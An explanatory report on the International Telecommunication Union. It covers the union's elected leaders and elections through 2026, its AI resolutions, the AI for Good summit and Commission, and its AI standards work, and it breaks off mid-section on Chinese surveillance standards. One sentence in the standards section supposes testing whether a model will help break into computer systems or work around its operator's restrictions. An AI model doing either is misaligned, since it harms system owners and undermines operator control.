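# The leadership of the International Telecommunication Union and its AI for Good programme

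## Who leads the ITU, and how much can its leaders decide?

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations specialized agency for digital technologies. Governments founded it in 1865 to coordinate telegraph signals across borders, and it now has 194 member states and a headquarters in Geneva. Most of its work is allocating radio spectrum, setting standards that let one country's networks connect to another's, and helping poorer countries get online. Its work on artificial intelligence is newer. The ITU runs AI for Good, a programme on using AI to address global problems, which is best known for its summit in Geneva. It also publishes technical standards that touch on AI and helps staff the UN's newer AI governance bodies. Houlin Zhao of China headed the agency from 2015 until the end of 2022. Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States succeeded him and won a second term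 in November 2026.

### Five elected officials

The ITU divides its technical work among three sectors. The Radiocommunication Sector coordinates the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits, partly through binding treaty law. The Telecommunication Standardization Sector (ITU-T) writes technical standards, which are voluntary unless a country writes them into law. The Telecommunication Development Sector helps countries extend networks and digital skills. Each sector has a bureau (a permanent staff under a director), and a General Secretariat serves the whole organisation.

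The ITU elects five officials, whereas other UN agencies elect only one head: the Secretary-General, the Deputy Secretary-General and the three bureau directors. They are chosen by the Plenipotentiary Conference, the ITU's highest decision-making body, which meets every four years. Each member state has one vote, unless it is behind on its payments, and the ballot is secret. According to the ITU, a winner needs votes from more than half of the delegations present and eligible to vote. If three ballots produce no majority, the two leading candidates go to a fourth. An official may serve at most two four-year terms in the same post, but may then stand for a different one.

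A bureau director therefore owes the job to the member states, just as the Secretary-General does. According to the ITU's results, Mario Maniewicz of Uruguay was re-elected director of the radiocommunication bureau at the 2022 conference with 174 votes, 35 more than Bogdan-Martin received for the top post. In CircleID's *ITU Secretary-General Elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin*, the standards consultant Anthony Rutkowski described the agency as a federation of four largely autonomous bodies, of which the Secretary-General runs only the General Secretariat. He still thought the job worth having, because its holder can coordinate the whole organisation and deploy resources. He blamed declining engagement in the ITU's work on a lack of vitality before 2022.

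Governments also control the ITU's money and policy. Between Plenipotentiary Conferences, the ITU Council, made up of 48 member states, meets every year to oversee the secretariat. It also prepares the strategic and financial plans for the next conference. Alexander (2026) writes in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* that the Council "holds the agency's purse strings". The Secretary-General can propose, organise and ask for funds, but cannot adopt a resolution.

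### The elections since 2014

The rule on terms allowed Zhao to hold elected office at the ITU for some 24 years. He spent eight years as director of the standardization bureau and eight as deputy before he stood for the top post in Busan, South Korea, in October 2014. The ITU (2014) announced that he had won all 152 votes. Member states re-elected him for a second term in 2018.

The contest for deputy at Busan was much harder. Malcolm Johnson of the United Kingdom won on the fourth ballot, beating Shola Taylor of Nigeria by 104 votes to 64, according to the ITU's *PP-14 Elections*.

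Bogdan-Martin also rose from within the ITU. She began in a policy post in the General Secretariat in the 1990s and was elected director of the development bureau in 2018. In Bucharest in September 2022, she defeated Rashid Ismailov of Russia by 139 votes to 25, becoming the first American to lead the ITU since 1965. Communications Daily's *American Bogdan-Martin Elected as First Woman to Lead ITU* (2022) reported that industry officials had expected the win but not the margin.

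That election was more political than the agency's technical work would suggest. Governments had argued for years over the UN's role in running the internet. According to Alexander, a former US official who managed the handover of US oversight of internet addresses, Russia and China favoured government control, while the United States and its allies wanted to keep the existing arrangement among companies, civil society and states. She adds that member states have kept rejecting Russian candidates for the ITU's leadership since the invasion of Ukraine.

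Tomas Lamanauskas of Lithuania was elected deputy on the same day in 2022, in a single ballot. He received 105 votes, against 59 for Chaesub Lee of South Korea, who had been elected head of the standardization bureau in 2014, and 12 for Gisa Fuatai Purcell of Samoa. Lamanauskas was working in the private sector at the time and had earlier headed the ITU's corporate strategy division (ITU, 2022).

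Four years later, in Doha, Bogdan-Martin ran unopposed. Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed* described her candidacy as "US-sponsored". On 12 November 2026 she received 164 of the 173 votes cast, and Pham's *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general* gives the same count. Alexander credits her first term with billions of dollars in connectivity pledges and a budget surplus, which came from tighter spending controls and the use of AI in translation. Alexander's assessment is friendly. She presents the Doha results as a victory for democratic states and bases part of her account of the first term on a US State Department statement.

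The election for deputy secretary-general ran into the next day. The Peninsula's *Bogdan-Martin re-elected ITU chief as deputy's election heads to third round* (2026) appeared on the morning of 13 November, and the third round did not produce a winner either. TeleSemana's *Adel Darwish es elegido secretario general adjunto de la UIT* (2026) gives the vote counts, most of them from the Brazilian outlet Teletime. In the first two ballots, Carlos Baigorri, the head of Brazil's telecoms regulator, received 56 votes to 54 for Adel Darwish of Bahrain. Some of Baigorri's supporters then switched to a candidate from the Bahamas, and Baigorri was eliminated in third place with 51 votes. Darwish, still on 54, reached the final round and won it with 90 of 177 votes, one more than a bare majority.

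Darwish has worked in telecommunications for more than 25 years, in companies, in government and at the ITU, where he has directed the regional office for the Arab States since 2020. Bahrain declared its support for him 16 months before the vote (Ministry of Transportation and Telecommunications, *Bahrain announces support for Adel Darwish's candidacy for ITU Deputy Secretary General*, 2025). The rules allowed Lamanauskas to seek a second term as deputy, but it is unclear whether he did, as TeleSemana's account of the race does not mention him.

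In the largest upset, Nele Leosk of Estonia unseated Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe as head of the development bureau. The ITU expected the new team to start on 1 January 2027 unless the conference decided otherwise, so the outgoing officials would stay in office through December 2026.

| Post | Until the end of 2026 | Next term |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary-General | Doreen Bogdan-Martin (United States) | Doreen Bogdan-Martin |
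| Deputy Secretary-General | Tomas Lamanauskas (Lithuania) | Adel Darwish (Bahrain) |
| Director, radiocommunication | Mario Maniewicz (Uruguay) | Eric Fournier (France) |
| Director, standardization | Seizo Onoe (Japan) | Seizo Onoe |
| Director, development | Cosmas Zavazava (Zimbabwe) | Nele Leosk (Estonia) |

### What member states have told the leaders to do about AI

The ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference adopted Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies*, at Bucharest in 2022, when AI for Good was already several years old. The resolution appears to be the conference's first on AI, since it cites no earlier one.

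Its narrowness goes back to the drafting. Canada and the United States submitted one of the proposals behind it, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), three weeks before the conference, and European administrations sent another. The North American draft had a separate clause to keep the ITU's AI work within its existing telecommunications mandate. The final text made that limit the opening condition for everything else, saying that the ITU should act on AI "within its mandate and core competencies". Under that condition, member states approved continued studies, information-sharing and training on AI that makes networks more efficient. They also approved work to foster the kind of networks on which other people can deploy AI.

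The Secretary-General received six instructions, all of them to be carried out in consultation with the three directors:

- coordinate the ITU's work under the resolution;
- focus that work on networks that support AI, and on AI that improves networks;
- work with other UN agencies on uses of AI for sustainable development, for instance through AI for Good;
- encourage the sharing of information and advice, particularly for developing countries;
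- look for chances to cooperate with other organisations;
- report every year to the Council, and to the next Plenipotentiary Conference.

The directors received one further instruction of their own, to keep supporting their sectors' work on AI in networks.

None of this includes the power to regulate AI or judge whether a system is safe. The resolution does not contain the words "risk", "safety", "ethics" or "governance"; its closest wording is that AI brings "both opportunities and challenges". Member states did no more on AI principles than note that others were already working on them, including UNESCO (the UN's agency for education, science and culture) and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

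The third instruction is much broader than the rest, because almost any helpful application of AI can count as a use for sustainable development, and Bogdan-Martin has used that latitude. In 2025 she started a review of all the ITU's work on AI, and in March 2026 she gave the Council the results in the ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). Staff from the General Secretariat and all three bureaux had listed more than 100 activities, scored them on criteria such as risk, funding and strategic priority, and considered which to expand, maintain or end. The list ranges from software that maps gaps in mobile coverage for disaster warnings to an advice service for small farmers in Lesotho.

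The review gives a fair idea of what a Secretary-General can do alone. Bogdan-Martin could order the inventory and arrange the results under three headings (solutions and knowledge, skills and capacity, standards and policy). She cited governments' decisions as the legal basis, including separate AI resolutions that the ITU's standardization assembly adopted in 2024 and its development conference adopted in 2025. She had to ask the Council for extra money.

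The deputies' role in the ITU's AI work is hard to trace. Resolution 214 gives the deputy no task. The deputy assists the Secretary-General and, according to TeleSemana, helps coordinate the three sectors, so both Johnson and Lamanauskas may well have dealt with AI. But the public record of their elections shows no AI portfolio for either. Lamanauskas's pledges in 2022 concerned partnerships for connectivity, carbon emissions and results-based management. For most of Johnson's time in office, the Plenipotentiary Conference had not yet adopted a resolution on AI.

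### The dispute at Doha

Governments submitted six proposals to the 2026 conference for changing Resolution 214. Rutkowski reviewed them a week before the opening in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution* and considered five of them modest. Those five came from the African group of states, the Arab group of states, the European association of postal and telecoms administrations, Australia, and China, India and Viet Nam jointly.

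The sixth, from the United States, went much further. The United States wanted to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout, delete references to shared concerns, and prohibit ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. The proposal was posted late, on 25 October, 15 days before delegates met, according to the ITU's list of the United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026). Rutkowski wanted the existing resolution kept, as the title of his piece indicates.

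President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that AI was now officially called super intelligence, and he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it. Borenstein (2026) observed in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* that the leaders who spoke afterwards kept saying "artificial intelligence".

The American position partly continued that of 2022, when Washington had also wanted to limit the ITU to telecommunications. But a ban on named subjects leaves the Secretary-General far less room for interpretation than a limit on scope does. Bogdan-Martin's report to the Council lists a training course called "AI governance in practice", which the ITU launched in October 2025 and has since taken to Asia-Pacific, Africa and the Americas. Under the text from the United States, which was also sponsoring her re-election, such a course would have been difficult to defend,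 as would the ITU's part in the secretariat of the UN's new AI bodies.

Outsiders cannot yet check whether delegates rewrote Resolution 214 or kept any of the American wording. The conference closed on 27 November, with 179 member states taking part and 158 signing its Final Acts, the document that collects its decisions. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* lists AI standards for security and interoperability among the agreed priorities, but adds that only authorised ITU users can open the provisional Final Acts.

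Press coverage allows a guess at what passed. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that member states reached consensus on their priorities. If they also adopted the resolution on AI by consensus, the American ban probably did not pass as drafted, since none of the other five proposals asked for anything so drastic. The renaming probably failed too, since both Gibson and Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) use the ordinary terms for AI, though this is weak evidence of what the text contains because journalists choose their own words.

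## How did AI for Good begin, who runs it and what has it produced?

AI for Good began five years before Resolution 214, as a conference in Geneva from 7 to 9 June 2017. The ITU organised it with the XPRIZE Foundation, an American nonprofit that runs prize competitions for technical breakthroughs. According to the ITU, more than 400 people took part, including the AI researchers Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Fei-Fei Li.

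The organisers mainly wanted to find uses for AI. According to TelecomTV's *ITU launches global dialogue on Artificial Intelligence for good*, they hoped to speed up work on poverty, hunger, health, education, equality and the environment, and to offer guidance on responsible development. The opening-day announcement, which appears in Robohub's *AI for Good Global Summit welcomes "new frontier" for sustainable development* (2017), also included a promise to look at ways of protecting against the unintended consequences of advances in AI.

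### Competing accounts of the founding

The ITU dates the programme to 2017 and traces the idea to its work with the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, a competition run by the XPRIZE Foundation. AI Commons, an initiative for sharing AI tools and knowledge, puts the start earlier, saying that XPRIZE designed the competition in 2015 and that a meeting between XPRIZE and ITU leaders in early 2016 laid the groundwork for the AI for Good summit. IT World Canada's *The summit of AI for social good* names one founder, Stephen Ibaraki, a technology investor and futurist who also sat on the steering committee and chaired its outreach.

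AI for Good seems to have begun as a partnership between the ITU and XPRIZE, with Ibaraki as one of its main organisers, rather than as the work of a single founder. Ibaraki took part in a briefing at UN headquarters in April 2017 and moderated the summit's welcome session two months later. The programme for that session, in the ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), lists the ITU and XPRIZE as the hosts, and IT World Canada describes Ibaraki's contribution as helping the two organisations reach leading figures in AI.

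Zhao's role is less clear. He had led the ITU since 2015, so the partnership with XPRIZE took shape under him and presumably needed his approval. He gave a welcome address at the first summit. But AI Commons does not name the leaders who met in 2016, and none of these accounts credits Zhao with the idea. It is safer to describe him as the head of the agency that hosted the summit and kept it going than as its inventor.

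Less prominent people did much of the planning. AI Commons thanks Reinhard Scholl and Frederic Werner, among others, and Scholl called the final meeting to order, according to a transcript in the ITU's *Closing Session* (2017). Werner was still at the ITU in September 2026, when GZERO Media interviewed him during the UN General Assembly about the risks and opportunities of AI for *Can AI work for everyone?* (2026). The ITU's announcements of the 2026 summit do not name a head of the programme, but they quote Bogdan-Martin, its most visible representative.

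### Partners, sponsors and year-round work

The ITU organises the summit and Switzerland co-convenes it. The number of UN partners has grown from 20 in 2017 to more than 50. XPRIZE was still a co-organiser of the summit planned for May 2020 (AIwire, 2020), but by 2025 the ITU no longer named it as one.

Companies have sponsored the event for most of its history. In 2019, Microsoft was the top sponsor and "strategic partner", and the next tier included the accounting firm PwC and the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, according to the ITU (2019). The ITU's *Geneva becomes world's capital of AI in July* (2026) lists Microsoft in the top tier again for 2026, beside the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. Government ministries from South Korea and Japan filled the second tier. Google, Lenovo and TikTok were among the "networking partners",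 and Cisco sponsored sessions.

Neither list gives amounts. Without them, or a budget for the whole programme, outsiders cannot work out what share of the cost is covered by companies or how badly losing a large sponsor would affect the summit.

The ITU also introduced a participation fee in 2026. Member states, UN agencies, civil society organisations and people under 18 still attended free, and ITU member companies and universities could get a discount. The ITU said the fee would improve the experience of attending.

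Outside the summit week, AI for Good runs an online platform with weekly sessions, according to Digital Watch's *AI for Good Global Summit 2025*. It also holds competitions for start-ups (the Innovation Factory), school-age teams that build robots, and programmers who work on problems such as running AI on very small devices. A separate AI Skills Coalition offers training with outside partners. On the programme's *About us* page, the ITU claims more than 37,000 active contributors in over 180 countries, though it is unclear what counts as active.

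### Growth under Bogdan-Martin

AI for Good moved online in 2020 because of the pandemic. It returned to Geneva as an in-person summit in July 2023, six months after Bogdan-Martin took office. A large gathering of humanoid robots there attracted press attention. Speakers the following year included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has warned about AI's dangers, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

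By 2025 the summit had moved to Palexpo, Geneva's main convention centre, and its agenda had shifted towards AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision. The ITU's *AI agents for good?* (2025) described these systems as potentially cheaper and more energy-efficient but harder to regulate. The 2026 summit, from 7 to 10 July, directly followed the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the same building. It featured brain-computer interfaces, autonomous vehicles, robots, a film festival and discussions of AI security and energy use.

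The ITU counts the 2026 event as its seventh summit, which appears to leave out the online years. Its attendance figures also need some care:

| Year | Participants, as counted by the ITU | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | More than 400 | The first summit |
| 2025 | More than 11,000, from 169 countries | The summit and a second UN event |
| 2026 | More than 12,000, from 177 countries | The summit and a second UN event |

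The second event in both years was part of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a long-running UN process on digital development. In its closing press release, the ITU (2025) put the combined attendance of the two events at 11,000. In a separate report on the summit, the ITU (2025) gave a figure of more than 11,000, from 170 countries, for AI for Good alone. The press release is the safer source, because the ITU used the combined figure again when it announced the next summit. AI for Good has clearly grown a great deal since 2017, but its own attendance in 2025 and 2026 is unknown.

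### The dispute over Abeba Birhane's keynote

The summit's growth has also brought complaints that companies have too much influence over it. The best-known case concerns Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. She gave a keynote on 8 July 2025 about the idea that technology can fix social problems.

Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, writes that she sent the organisers an abstract more than a month before her talk and her slides a week before. Two hours before the talk, they told her it needed substantial changes. They said she could either turn it into an informal conversation without slides or remove the material they objected to. She took out references to Gaza, Palestine and Israel, and replaced "genocide" with "war crimes". She refused to remove a slide that read "No AI for War Crimes". The organisers told her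 to withdraw, but about ten minutes later they changed their minds.

Birhane gave more detail in *AI for good, with caveats*, an interview with Goudarzi (2025). The disputed slide carried the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers suggested she could keep it if she added hundreds of other logos, so that it would not single out those companies. She had already removed a slide accusing Meta of illegally downloading data. Birhane believes the organisers gave way because another speaker suggested she contact *The New York Times*.

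The ITU told Coda Story that speakers were free to give their "personal viewpoints" on what technology does in society. It did not deny asking for the cuts. Birhane said at the time that nobody from the ITU or the summit had contacted her or apologised.

Her account of what happened is therefore fairly reliable, especially since she published both the original and censored slides. The organisers' motive is less clear. A UN agency might avoid the words "Israel" and "genocide" for fear of offending member states, whatever its sponsors thought, but that does not explain the changes to the company logos. Microsoft had been the top sponsor in 2019 and would be in the top tier again in 2026. Birhane does not report that any company asked for the changes, but organisers who depend on sponsors may protect them without being asked.

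Birhane also counted the speakers on the main stage that year. Of 82, she found that 37 came from industry, five from universities and three from civil society organisations. The other 37 fell outside those three groups. Industry therefore supplied less than half of the speakers, but more than seven for every one from a university.

Other critics have gone further than Birhane. A week before one of the Geneva summits, AI scholars and human rights advocates published an open letter, *No AI for Atrocity Crimes; No Safe Space for Complicit Tech Companies*, calling on the UN to stop lending legitimacy to companies they consider complicit in war crimes.

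### The AI for Good Global Commission

A year after the dispute, Bogdan-Martin gave business leaders a more permanent role. On 2 July 2026 she launched the AI for Good Global Commission with Paul Kagame, president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce. Kagame and Benioff co-chair it for an initial term, according to Telecompaper's *ITU formally launches 'AI for Good Global Commission'*. Bogdan-Martin is permanent vice-chair, and the ITU supplies the secretariat.

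IT Edge News' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good* lists all 44 founding members. Of these, 27 run or represent companies, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Another heads the GSMA, the trade association for mobile operators. Eight hold government office, including the presidents of Estonia and Iceland, and six come from international organisations. The governments of the United States and China have no seat, although companies from both countries do. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026), published the day before the launch, mentioned a policymaker from Saudi Arabia, but the published list does not include one.

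The Commission has no power to make rules. Its members meet once a year at the summit and issue what its *About the Commission* page describes as calls to action, each with "concrete initiatives" attached. Their three chosen subjects are public trust in AI, access to the infrastructure and skills it requires, and its use on global problems. The Commission's *Strategic Overview* raises a wider range of questions, such as what happens when a few companies hold most of the computing power and data, and whether reliance on AI could weaken young people's judgment. These questions are awkward for a body that includes the heads of Nvidia and Amazon. Their membership could make the Commission's conclusions more useful if the companies accept them, or it could keep the difficult questions off the agenda.

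Civil society groups objected within days. More than 45 organisations and experts backed a joint letter, according to ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026). In ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), they welcomed the ITU's work on AI but argued that governments and companies should not shape AI governance alone. They asked for independent civil society and academic members, a regular way for outside experts to contribute, and an explanation of how the Commission relates to the UN's other AI bodies.

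Two members of the Commission come from nonprofits: Jesper Brodin chairs The B Team, a group led by business figures, and Father Eric Salobir, an adviser to the Holy See, leads the Human Technology Foundation. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, therefore slightly overstated the case in reporting that civil society and academic voices were missing altogether. But neither nonprofit resembles the digital rights and child safety groups that signed the letter, and no member is listed with a university post. Sonia Livingstone, a London School of Economics professor who signed the letter, told Stokel-Walker that groups working with vulnerable people are the quickest to hear from the people AI affects.

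The Commission's page now promises new members who will broaden its "stakeholder perspectives", a line that was not in an earlier version. The ITU may have added it in response to the letter, although the page does not mention the dispute.

It is too early to judge the Commission by its results. At its first meeting, on 8 July, members called for urgent action on trust, fair access and practical uses of AI, according to the ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). The announcement included no funding, deadline or named project for this action, and the Commission does not appear to have published a report since. Neither its page nor its *Strategic Overview* explains who pays for its work. Axios expected the members to struggle to agree on concrete goals across so many legal systems and political interests, and thought efforts to reach the 2.2 billion people still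 offline were more promising.

The ITU cites the Broadband Commission for Sustainable Development, which it set up with UNESCO in 2010, as the model for the new Commission, and credits it with shaping policy and attracting investment. Stokel-Walker is more critical, because a quarter of the world's population remains offline after 15 years of advocacy. That figure alone is not a fair test, because the Broadband Commission could not build networks and nobody knows how many people would be offline without it. The new Commission's effect will also be hard to judge. If AI reaches more people, its members will be able to claim some of the credit without showing that they caused it.

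### Has it done any good?

Birhane told Goudarzi that the organisers take pride in attendance, sponsorship and the number of apps built, when the proper measure is whether people's lives improve. Giulio Coppi of the digital rights group Access Now told Stokel-Walker that the 2026 summit had spent the week listening to industry's idea of "good", and his organisation planned a rival event called "Not AI for Good".

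By contrast, the ITU's *From principles to practice* (2026) describes the summit as the UN's leading platform for "identifying, showcasing and scaling real-world AI solutions", and claims that it shows AI already improving healthcare, education and disaster response.

It is easy to confirm that AI for Good identifies and showcases projects, but the ITU's announcements contain little evidence that it scales them. The AI Skills Coalition, for example, aimed to train 10,000 people in 2025, with an emphasis on developing countries. When the ITU closed the 2026 summit, it announced three new partners for the coalition and highlighted its ambassador, the musician will.i.am, but did not say how many people had completed the training. Even a total would not show what they learned or whether they used it.

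The other project, the Global Initiative on AI for Food Systems, brought the ITU together with three UN food and agriculture agencies to raise farm productivity and food security. The ITU listed it among the key outcomes of the 2025 summit but did not mention it in its closing announcement a year later. The work may well have continued, but the ITU had counted the creation of a partnership as an outcome when it was a first step.

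Some of the summit's products are easier to verify. In 2025 the ITU and other standards organisations released two papers on detecting deepfakes and checking where images and video come from. They also opened a database of AI standards from five organisations to help developers avoid duplicating one another's work. The papers and database are modest and useful, but they help standards writers more directly than the poor or sick people in the summit's promotional material.

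The ITU's closing announcements for 2025 and 2026 cite no independent evaluation of any project. The closest thing to an assessment of the whole portfolio is the review that Bogdan-Martin sent to the Council in March 2026, and the ITU's own staff did the scoring. Outsiders could evaluate at least some of the work, for example by comparing the harvests of farmers who use the advice service in Lesotho with those of similar farmers who do not.

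## What do the ITU's AI standards cover, and who shapes them?

The ITU wrote technical standards long before it ran AI summits. When two manufacturers follow the same standard, their equipment can work together, so a network operator that buys from one can later buy from the other. Companies compete over standards because a firm whose design becomes the standard has a head start on rivals that must adapt to it.

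### How a proposal becomes a standard

The ITU calls its standards Recommendations. Every four years, member states meet at the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly to decide what ITU-T will study. Governments, companies and universities then do the work in ten study groups. Members propose new standards in writing and negotiate the drafts, and the final text goes to the membership for approval. Recommendations are voluntary, but a buyer can require compliance with them in a contract.

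When a subject is unfamiliar, a study group can first set up a focus group, a temporary body that people from any member state can join even if their employer is not an ITU member. The focus group's reports can become standards only after a study group takes them up.

Recommendation Y.3172, on machine learning in networks, began this way. Study Group 13, which works on future networks, created a focus group on machine learning for 5G in November 2017, according to *A Flexible Machine Learning-Aware Architecture for Future WLANs* (2019). The focus group designed a common structure for adding machine learning to any kind of network. ITU-T approved the resulting standard on 22 June 2019, as its work record, ITU's *Architectural framework for machine learning in future networks including IMT-2020* (2019), shows. (IMT-2020 is the ITU's name for 5G.)

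The standard divides a machine learning application into a chain of parts, or "pipeline", which *Towards autonomic orchestration of machine learning pipelines in future networks* (2021) describes:

- a source supplies data from the network, such as traffic levels;
- a collector gathers the data and a preprocessor prepares it;
- a model makes a prediction from it;
- a policy stage applies the operator's rules to the prediction;
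- a "sink", the part of the network being adjusted, receives the result.

An operator states its goal, and a control program called an orchestrator assembles and installs a suitable pipeline. The operator can first try the pipeline in a sandbox, a test area separate from the live network. Y.3172 sets requirements for deployment, interfaces and management. It has a section on security, but none on how accurate a model must be.

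It is hard to tell whose ideas went into the ITU standard Y.3172, because the field for supporting members in its work record is empty.

Researchers have used Y.3172. The 2019 paper applied its structure to Wi-Fi, and *Usage of Network Simulators in Machine-Learning-Assisted 5G/6G Networks* (2020) proposed putting simulators in the sandbox, so that a model could be tried out on a simulated network. The 2021 paper dealt with automating the orchestrator. It is unclear how many commercial operators have adopted the standard.

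### The range of the work

ITU-T had published about 200 AI standards by January 2026 and was developing about 200 more, according to ITU's *Report on the implementation of the strategic plan* (2026). These figures depend on what the ITU counts as an AI standard. AI is a small part of the sector's output. ITU-T approved 1,225 new and revised Recommendations on all subjects between 2022 and 2025.

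Six of the 11 focus groups active in those years had AI in their names:

| Subject of the focus group | Years active | Reports produced by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 2018–2023 | 36 |
| Environmental efficiency of AI and other new technologies | 2019–2022 | 20 |
| Autonomous and assisted driving | 2019–2022 | 3 |
| Natural disaster management | 2020–2024 | 5 |
| Digital agriculture | 2021–2024 | 5 |
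| Telecoms networks designed around AI | 2024– | None |

Networks are the ITU's traditional field, and Y.3172 is typical of its work on them. Multimedia is mainly the responsibility of Study Group 21, which the 2024 assembly created by merging two older groups. Its subjects include authenticity, meaning ways to check where a picture or recording came from and whether someone has altered it. The 2024 assembly also revised a resolution on telephone fraud to account for voice cloning.

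The focus group on environmental efficiency finished in December 2022, before much of the recent boom in data centres for AI. The ITU returned to the subject on 16 November 2026, when it launched a pledge on AI's environmental footprint with the presidency of that year's UN climate conference. Signatories promise measurable action in line with internationally recognised standards, using low- or zero-emission power, according to the ITU (2026). This requires an agreed way to measure energy use, so the pledge could give the ITU's standards a practical purpose.

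The health group was the most productive. The ITU and the World Health Organization (WHO) set it up in July 2018, after discussions at that year's AI for Good summit. Thomas Wiegand, a German engineer, chaired it, and Stephen Ibaraki, one of the summit's main organisers, was vice-chair. Hospitals often have little way of knowing whether a diagnostic program they are offered is as accurate as its maker says, and the group wanted to help with this problem.

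In 2019, members of the group outlined a benchmarking framework in *The Lancet* for comparing such programs. The group then wrote documents on ethics, regulation, data, training and evaluation, and subgroups applied the approach to areas including eye disease, dentistry, malaria detection and symptom checkers. The WHO could adopt the medical parts as guidelines, and the ITU could adopt the technical parts as Recommendations. A longer-lasting Global Initiative on AI for Health took over in 2023, with the UN's intellectual property agency as a third partner. The ITU credits the initiative with "robust assessment frameworks" and worked examples that national medicines regulators can adapt. It is unclear how many regulators have done so, or whether patients have benefited.

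### Standards for advanced general-purpose models

The ITU does not appear to have any standard for testing the safety of advanced general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. Such a standard might describe how to test whether a model will help someone break into a computer system, or whether it will work around its operator's restrictions. The health group's evaluation work is the nearest equivalent, but it concerns programs with a defined medical task. Study Group 17 also works on AI security.

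One reason for the gap is the mandate members have given ITU-T. At New Delhi in October 2024, the standardization assembly adopted *Resolution 101* (2024), which builds on the Plenipotentiary Conference's resolution on AI. Members instructed the study groups to keep applying AI to telecommunications, including network management, energy, reliability and security, and to review their existing AI standards from time to time. They asked the director of the standardization bureau to share information about this work and, with the ITU's other leaders, to support AI for Good, look for chances to cooperate on standards and advise developing countries.

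Members mentioned "trustworthiness" only in connection with AI in telecommunications. The word "safe" occurs once, in the title of a UN General Assembly resolution they cited.

Some countries may have wanted more than Resolution 101. APT's *New Res (AI)*, from the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity, a regional body of governments, lists a proposed resolution "to ensure Artificial Intelligence safety and trustworthiness in telecommunications/ICTs". Its title is otherwise very similar to that of Resolution 101, so it was probably an earlier proposal for the same assembly, though it was still limited to telecommunications.

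In her report to the Council, Bogdan-Martin says Resolution 101 underscores the ITU's "recognized mandate to develop trusted, international AI standards". This overstates the resolution, which covers only AI that supports telecommunications. The Doha conference does not seem to have widened the mandate much. Gibson's list of agreed priorities gives the purpose of AI standards as "more efficient, resilient" communications technology.

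### Lee and Onoe

Chaesub Lee of South Korea directed the standardization bureau from 2015 to 2022. He won the post in the first round of voting (ARRL, *The ITU Elects a New Secretary General*) and a second term with 174 votes (Intellectual Property Watch, *UN International Telecommunication Union Re-Elects Leadership Another Four Years*, 2018). The 5G focus group and five of the six groups in the table began while he was director.

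Lee deserves some credit for this, but it is hard to say how much, because study groups can create focus groups themselves, as Study Group 13 did for 5G, while the director's staff provide the secretariat. His own views on AI are harder to establish than what his bureau supported.

Seizo Onoe of Japan succeeded him in January 2023, after winning 93 votes, as listed in the ITU's published election results, *选举*. Onoe joined Japan's state telephone company in 1982, became chief technology officer of the mobile operator NTT Docomo in 2012 and later ran standards strategy for its parent company, according to 日本時事新聞's *ITU電気通信標準化局長に尾上誠蔵氏が再選 2030年末まで2期目* (2026). He was the only candidate for the post in November 2026, and his second term runs until the end of 2030.

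When the 2024 assembly ended, Onoe named his top priorities as "impactful standards", strong industry engagement and support for developing countries, as quoted in Telecom Review's *ITU Members Agree on AI and Metaverse Standards*. These priorities apply to standards in general and give little sign of his views on AI. His campaign page, *ONOE Seizo*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also stresses industry engagement and collaboration with other organisations.

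By the end of 2025, only one of the AI focus groups was still running. Focus groups are meant to close, so this doesn't necessarily mean that Onoe has lost interest. The study groups continue, and the work on health has moved into a successor initiative.

### Joint work with ISO and IEC

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical and electronic technology, also set AI standards. They have done more than the ITU on AI in general, and in 2023 they published a joint standard on how organisations should manage their AI systems. The three bodies coordinate through a partnership called World Standards Cooperation.

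The first International AI Standards Summit took place alongside the 2024 assembly in New Delhi, and the second in Seoul in December 2025. In a joint statement at Seoul, the organisers committed to cooperating on responsible AI.

The database of AI standards that they opened at the 2025 AI for Good summit is more concrete. It started with about 700 standards and related publications from the three bodies, as well as from the engineering society IEEE and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. The UK's Alan Turing Institute also helped through its AI Standards Hub. The partners were responding to the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement that called for an exchange of information on AI standards. But developers still have to decide which of several overlapping standards to follow.

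### The dispute over Chinese influence

In December 2019, the Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* reported that, according to leaked ITU documents, ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. According to Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019), the standards would let different companies' surveillance equipment work together. Axios linked the proposals to an industry that had grown partly by supplying China's repression of the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

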